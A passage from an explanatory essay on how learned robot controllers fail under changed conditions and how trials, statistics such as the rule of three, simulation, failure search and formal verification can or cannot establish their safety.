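Guo and colleagues scored separately whether the robot chose the right target and whether it completed the movement. When they swapped the objects in the spatial tasks, π0.5 scored 45.5% for choice and 43.8% for completion. It nearly always completed the movement after choosing correctly, so its failures came mainly from choosing the wrong target. In a separate experiment on tasks about colour, size and shape, the same model scored 75.7% for choice and 42.0% for completion after a swap, so there it had trouble with the movements as well. A success rate can't separate these two kinds of failure, and it can also miss changes in how the robot moves. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that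 a model may keep succeeding under changed conditions while moving differently.

### More varied recordings

The obvious remedy is to break the accidental links in the training data. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the error much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment with coins spread over only the last fifth of each training level, and the character then went for coins anywhere.

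Robots have also benefited from more varied training. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 recordings with varied cameras, lighting, objects and wording. Its score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its success rate with changed viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, although the new training viewpoints were only 5 degrees away from those in the test. The recordings did not vary the arm's starting posture, and the success rate with changed postures remained low, at 30.3%.

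More demonstrations of the same kind help much less. When Guo and colleagues doubled them from 25 to 50 per task, scores rose slightly, but the gap between familiar instructions and new combinations of familiar words widened from 54.9 to 55.8 points. A better base network did not solve the problem either. One network answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, but the controller built on it scored only 6.3% for choosing the right target after a swap.

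Ai and colleagues also broadened their data by including failed and clumsy attempts. Labels give the network each attempt's speed and quality and mark where the robot made mistakes. In use, the robot always receives the labels for top quality and no mistakes. Without the labels, or without the attempts that earlier models had made on their own, π0.7 did worse on every task in the comparison.

### Corrections on the robot's own path

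Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger to address growing errors directly. The learner first copies the expert, then acts alone. The expert gives the right action for each situation the learner gets into, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

Their guarantee limits the number of extra wrong steps to about uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert needs two steps to recover, the earlier 100-step example gives 0.2 wrong steps instead of 5. If the robot has dropped a glass, no expert can recover, and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, consulting the expert during training is no better than plain imitation.

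On a physical robot, the method also requires letting an unfinished controller make mistakes, with someone ready to step in. Developers still do this, and the training data for π0.7 include human interventions. Ai and colleagues' comparison was about the robot's own attempts, so it did not measure how much the interventions contributed.

### Alarms for unfamiliar situations

A run-time failure detector is a separate program that monitors a robot while it works and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. It might measure how much the current images or the network's internal activity differ from those in training. It might also compare the outputs of several controllers trained on the same recordings, because disagreement suggests that the recordings do not determine the right action. De Haan and colleagues used such disagreement to decide which situations to show to the expert.

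Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 tasks a day and fails at 50. A detector that catches 80% of the failures but also flags 10% of the successes will raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms are correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more failures.

Unfamiliar situations are also not always dangerous, as the simulated runner's frequent wins against the randomly moving blocker showed.

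The error of the player that shoots at the east goal would be especially hard to detect, because the pitch and the ball look normal and the robot moves as it did in training. Several controllers trained on the same recordings would probably all shoot east, so comparing them would not reveal the error. The detector would need separate information about which goal the team is attacking, for example from the software that relays the referee's decisions.

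## What trials can establish about a learned controller

The value of an alarm depends on how often the robot fails, which engineers usually estimate by running trials and counting failures. In a small turning test by Haarnoja and colleagues, the learned controller fell in 3 of 13 trials and the scripted one in none of 10.

The reported speeds leave out the falls. The team timed the middle 90 degrees of each turn, which takes about 0.55 seconds at the learned controller's 2.85 rad/s. If each fall adds the 0.93 seconds the robot needs to get up, the average over all 13 trials rises to 0.77 seconds, or about 2.05 rad/s. That is still almost three times the script's speed, but a smaller advantage than the reported speeds suggest.

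The fall rates are much less certain. A controller that falls in a share p of its turns has a probability of (1 − p)¹⁰ of completing ten in a row without falling. This probability drops to 5% when p is about 26%, so at 95% confidence the script could fall in up to about a quarter of its turns. For the learned controller, 3 falls in 13 trials are compatible with fall rates from about 5% to 54%. Three or more falls would occur only 2.5% of the time at the lower limit, as would three or fewer at the upper limit.

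These counts do not even establish that the script is steadier. If both controllers fell equally often, all three falls would happen to land among the learned controller's 13 trials with probability

13/23 × 12/22 × 11/21 ≈ 0.16

The team had also tuned the script to turn as fast as possible while staying upright "on most trials", so an occasional fall would not be surprising.

### The rule of three

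The calculation for the script works for any number of clean trials. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
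|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Showing that a robot falls in fewer than 1 in 10,000 turns takes about 30,000 turns without a fall. At one turn a minute, that is 500 hours of testing. An OP3 plays for five to ten minutes on a charge, so it would need at least 3,000 charges. Its hips would also loosen long before the end, so the robot would be in a different condition in the last trials than in the first.

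A single fall raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. The robot also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A robot that falls on average once in 10,000 turns has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a fall, while one that falls once in 100,000 has a 74% chance.

### How far a car must drive to prove itself

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND. They asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rule of three gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

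Measuring a death rate takes much longer than setting an upper limit on it. With x deaths, the relative error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which at human drivers' death rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
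| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The safer the cars are, the longer it takes to measure their safety. The death rate for human drivers also changes in the meantime: it has fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving alone before putting them on sale.

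Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo has almost covered the first distance in the table. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The article adds that this is too few to analyse fatal crashes separately. The assumption of no deaths no longer holds. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was fatally hit by another car, as the Tucson.com article *Data* reports. If that counts as a failure, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace they would take 55 years to drive 11 billion miles.

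Injury crashes are common enough that we can compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers, or roughly 185 against 1,026. Researchers at IIHS, the American insurers' safety institute, independently studied an earlier 50 million miles and found 81% fewer. Trials can therefore establish a lot about frequent failures, at least on the roads where the cars drove.

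### Clean trials in the wrong place

Those roads were all in a few American cities. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that it hardly ever snows there and that the comparison excludes motorways. Results can also differ between the cities. IIHS found 68% fewer crashes overall but 4% more in Austin. In May 2026, Waymo suspended its motorway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that combined totals can make unusual cases seem less important.

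A controller's failure rate in use is an average over kinds of situation, weighted by how common each one is, just as its return in self-play is an average over opponents. Trials can limit only the failure rates in the situations they include, however many trials are run. If a soccer robot completes 30,000 clean trials on dry turf, but 2% of its matches are on wet turf, where it always falls, its failure rate in use is 2%, which is 200 times the 0.01% limit the trials seemed to establish.

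Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, measured such a drop on a real two-armed robot cleaning up a spill. The robot succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with a white towel and a short blue mug of the kind it had trained with. With a checked towel and a tall cyan mug, the same controller succeeded in 28%. The first result alone would have given a 95% interval of about 66–90%, which is valid only for the white towel and blue mug.

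Retraining has a similar effect, because it produces a new controller that nobody has tested. In the same study, further training raised a towel-folding controller's success rate from 56% to 92%. Further training can also make a controller worse. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at Toyota Research Institute, describes a general controller for many tasks, which the team trained further on single tasks. This made it substantially worse at turning a cup upside down in simulation. In 89 of 200 trials the robot never left its starting position, although the conditions were those it had trained in. The fault did not appear when the team deliberately altered the conditions. The team points out that its error margins apply to one trained network and don't include the chance variation between training runs.

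A test plan could try to include every situation, but the number of combinations grows too fast. Consider ten conditions in a soccer match: the floor, the lighting, the battery charge, the wear in the hips, the delay in the commands, the robot's starting posture, and the positions and speeds of the ball and the opponent. With five settings for each, there are

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations

Testing each combination once, at a minute per trial, would take more than 18 years without a break. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% in every combination would take 300 times as long.

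Engineers can run fewer trials by testing every pair of settings, such as a worn hip with a wet floor, instead of every full combination. With ten conditions and five settings for each, one trial covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen trials are enough to cover them all. These trials will miss many failures that need three conditions together, and continuous quantities such as the ball's position have far more than five settings.

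Random sampling avoids the need to try every combination, because the rule of three holds however many combinations exist, as long as each trial is an independent draw from the situations of use. But drawing such a sample requires knowing how often each situation will occur, which is hard before the robot is in use. The result is also only an average. Even 30,000 random trials would reach at most 0.3% of these combinations, and an opponent looking for weaknesses, like the one that beat KataGo, will not choose its situations at random.

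### Comparing two controllers with fewer trials

Developers often need to know only which of two controllers is better. Even this comparison takes care, because they can usually run just 10 to 60 trials per controller on a real robot. If they run an ordinary significance test after every trial and stop at the first significant result, each additional test raises the risk of finding a difference where none exists.

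Snyder and colleagues designed a method called STEP that lets testers check the results after every trial. The testers set a maximum number of trials, such as 500, and an acceptable risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist, such as 5%. The method spreads that risk evenly, so in this example each trial may add at most 0.01 percentage points. Before testing starts, a computer works out which scores after each trial would be strong enough evidence to stop.

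| Comparison on real robots | Success rates | Trials run per controller | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less or more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19–23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8–13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, more or fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | Undecided |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different controllers | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided |

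STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing methods, and the saving was largest in hard comparisons. Such comparisons can still take many trials, though. To confirm the two differences with the carrot, the researchers calculate that they would have needed to allow for about 500 trials per controller, roughly ten times the usual number. STEP handles only success or failure, but *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores, which can reveal a difference sooner.

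The Toyota team focused on comparing controllers fairly. Testers ran the controllers in random order without knowing which one they were running. They placed the objects by matching the live camera picture to a reference image, and tested every controller on the same arrangement before setting up the next. The team ran 50 trials for each combination of task, controller and condition on real robots, and usually 200 in simulation.

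This effort revealed a difference that a handful of trials would have missed. On familiar simulated tasks, controllers trained first on many tasks and then on one did clearly better than single-task controllers in only 3 of 16 cases. When the team altered the conditions, the number rose to 10 of 16. Broad training therefore mainly helped the robots cope with change.

The same study shows why such trials can't establish very low failure rates. A second group rechecked about 27% of some 2,700 real trials and disagreed with the first on success or failure in 2.31% of them. If testers misjudge one trial in 50, they cannot measure a failure rate of one in 10,000, however many trials they run. The team also made its tasks hard on purpose, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences are easiest to detect, so its absolute success rates depend heavily on how difficult it made each task.

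### Testing inside generated video

Simulated trials are cheaper, but building accurate models of cloth, liquids and people takes months. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) instead uses Veo 2, a video generator, after further training on recordings of robots. The generator takes the current view from four cameras and the robot's next movements, and produces the views that should follow. The controller uses these images to choose its next movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

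The team compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, using eight versions of a controller. In ordinary scenes, rankings of the versions based on the generated videos were accurate. The researchers then edited the first image to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best version, predicted and real success rates across these changes correlated at 0.86. In both the videos and the real trials, the toys lowered the success rate least and the unfamiliar objects lowered it most. The videos also showed one way that unfamiliar objects caused failures, when a robot told to pick up a pink brush went for a familiar banana instead.

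Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. For example, predictions of 10, 20 and 30% would correlate perfectly with real rates of 50, 70 and 90%. The predicted rates in this study were also too low, so the videos are better suited to choosing between controllers than to deciding whether one is safe enough.

The method assumes that the video model has learned enough physics. The model still makes mistakes with contact, especially with small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Soccer would be demanding because walking and kicking depend on brief contacts. An eight-second video is long enough to show a player getting up and shooting, but not a match. Because the model outputs only images, a worn gear or an overloaded knee would go unnoticed unless it changed what the cameras could see.

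### Searching for failures

Random trials, real or simulated, mostly test situations that the robot handles well. A search uses each result to choose a harder trial. In falsification, engineers define a safety margin, a number that drops below zero when the robot fails, such as the distance between its foot and the nearest person. An optimisation program then varies the starting positions, the friction or the pushes to make the margin as small as possible.

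Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, also considers how likely a failure is. It looks for the sequence of disturbances d₁, d₂, d₃, … that ends in failure and has the highest value of

log p(d₁) + log p(d₂) + log p(d₃) + …

where p is the probability of each disturbance. This favours a fall after a few ordinary pushes over one that requires an earthquake.

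Suppose a robot falls only after three strong forward pushes in a row, and one push in 20 is strong and forward. Random testing would need about 20³ = 8,000 sequences of three pushes to find the fall. A search that keeps whichever push tilts the robot furthest, and continues from there, would need about 20 tries for each push, or 60 in all. The search is faster only if the tilt grows with each strong forward push. If the robot tilted no more than usual until the third, the search would do no better than random testing.

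The adversarial goalkeepers came from a search of this kind. The Gemini Robotics team also used its video simulator to search for failures, with a language model selecting scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. When the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!", it touched a person's hand on the way to the block. When it was told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The robot made the same mistakes when the researchers recreated these scenes with real props.

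These discoveries are valuable because nobody had to get hurt to make them. But the team reports examples without a failure rate, and a search doesn't directly provide one because it deliberately favours bad cases. Ten failures in 1,000 searched trials do not mean the robot fails 1% of the time. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety, since it may have used the wrong margin or started in the wrong place. A search can find only failures that the simulator can reproduce.

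### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification replaces trials with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a given range. One method for neural networks is to calculate the range of each unit's output from the ranges of its inputs. For example, if a unit outputs 2a − b, or zero if that is negative, with a between 0 and 1 and b between 0.5 and 1, then 2a − b is between −1 and 1.5, so the output is between 0 and 1.5. The next layer takes that range as an input, and so on through to the motor commands. If the final range for a knee stays within the permitted angles, no input in the original range, tested or not, can produce a forbidden command.

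The ranges tend to be wider than necessary. If a later unit subtracts this output from itself, the true answer is always 0, but the method gives a range from −1.5 to 1.5 because it treats the two copies as independent. It may therefore fail to prove something true. More exact methods split the problem into cases according to which units are active, and the number of cases can double with each unit.

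Engineers have proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that have a few hundred units each. The DeepMind soccer player's controller is not much bigger, with 640 units in three hidden layers. But even if each unit had only two modes, there would be up to 2⁶⁴⁰ cases to check, a number with 193 digits. The real units are harder to analyse because they follow a curve when their input is negative. Proofs about a model with billions of coefficients are much further out of reach.

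Verification faces other obstacles besides size. A proof about motor commands doesn't show that the robot will stay upright, because that also depends on its body and the floor. Engineers can include equations for both, but the proof then applies only if the real floor has the assumed friction and the gears are intact. There is also no formula for which camera images contain a child, so nobody can yet prove that a network will "never kick a child". A simple protective layer, such as a distance monitor, is easier to verify, but the proof still has to assume that the sensor works.

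### Experiments without a theory

All these methods require someone to describe in advance the situations or properties that matter. The philosopher Viola Schiaffonati doubts that designers of autonomous robots can do this well enough. *Explorative Experiments* (Schiaffonati, 2022) argues that they face "severe uncertainty", a lack of knowledge that is hard to express even as probabilities. One source is the complexity of the robot, especially if it learns, because its designers choose only a family of possible controllers and the data determine which one it uses. The other is the robot's interaction with surroundings that nobody knows beforehand.

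Schiaffonati's main example is a team of robots that searches a building for victims after a gas leak. The robots could have long-range sensors and move slowly, or have short-range sensors and move fast. According to Schiaffonati, rescuers cannot work out from any theory which is better before they send the robots in. A smaller example is a robot whose designers did not include obstacles in their model. Its behaviour when it meets a round obstacle is almost impossible to predict, because errors in detecting the obstacle, choosing a response and moving can combine.

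A traditional experiment in natural science tests a theory, and the experimenter controls the relevant factors from outside. Schiaffonati thinks that robot trials, by contrast, often test whether a machine does its job. The designers usually run these trials, and some of the relevant factors become apparent only once the robot is at work. Schiaffonati calls such trials explorative experiments. They resemble exploratory experiments in science, which look for regularities where no theory exists, but their purpose is to improve a machine.

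If designers can't predict the risks, they should introduce robots gradually, watch what happens, stay able to stop, and limit the possible harm. Schiaffonati takes these conditions from a framework by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Rescue robots, for instance, would start in small buildings without victims and move on to larger ones. Schiaffonati rejects the idea that better design or more testing could remove the uncertainty.

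An engineer could reply that this gives up on prediction too early. Schiaffonati acknowledges that methods for predicting performance in new settings existed in 2022 but considers them at an early stage, and they have improved since. The Gemini Robotics team correctly ranked the effects of new backgrounds and objects before testing them on real robots, which is the kind of prediction assumed to be missing in the rescue example. Rescuers could now simulate both designs in thousands of buildings and choose the one that does better in most of them. The Toyota team's results show that careful statistics can reveal differences that casual trials would miss.

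This reply is convincing where engineers can list what varies. They can add round obstacles to a simulator, for example, once someone thinks of them. The reply is weaker where the list is incomplete, because more trials cannot make up for an obstacle that none of them include. The video simulator also needed real trials to show it could be trusted, and their success does not necessarily extend to a walking robot or a wet pitch. So Schiaffonati seems to be wrong that prediction is impossible in such cases, but right that entering a new setting remains an experiment.

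Kalra and Paddock reached a similar recommendation from statistics alone. Because they expected uncertainty to remain after any feasible amount of testing, they called for pilot studies and for rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Waymo has expanded from city to city in roughly this way, and its problem with motorway construction sites was discovered on the road.

Explorative experiments in turn need statistics, because introducing robots gradually requires a rule for when to take the next step. Suppose a soccer team decides to admit spectators once its robots have played 300 matches in an empty hall without leaving the pitch. If spectators make no difference, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% per match for the rate at which a robot leaves the pitch. At that rate, the chance of this happening at least once in the next 50 matches would still be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or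 about 39%, so the organisers would be wise to put up a barrier as well.
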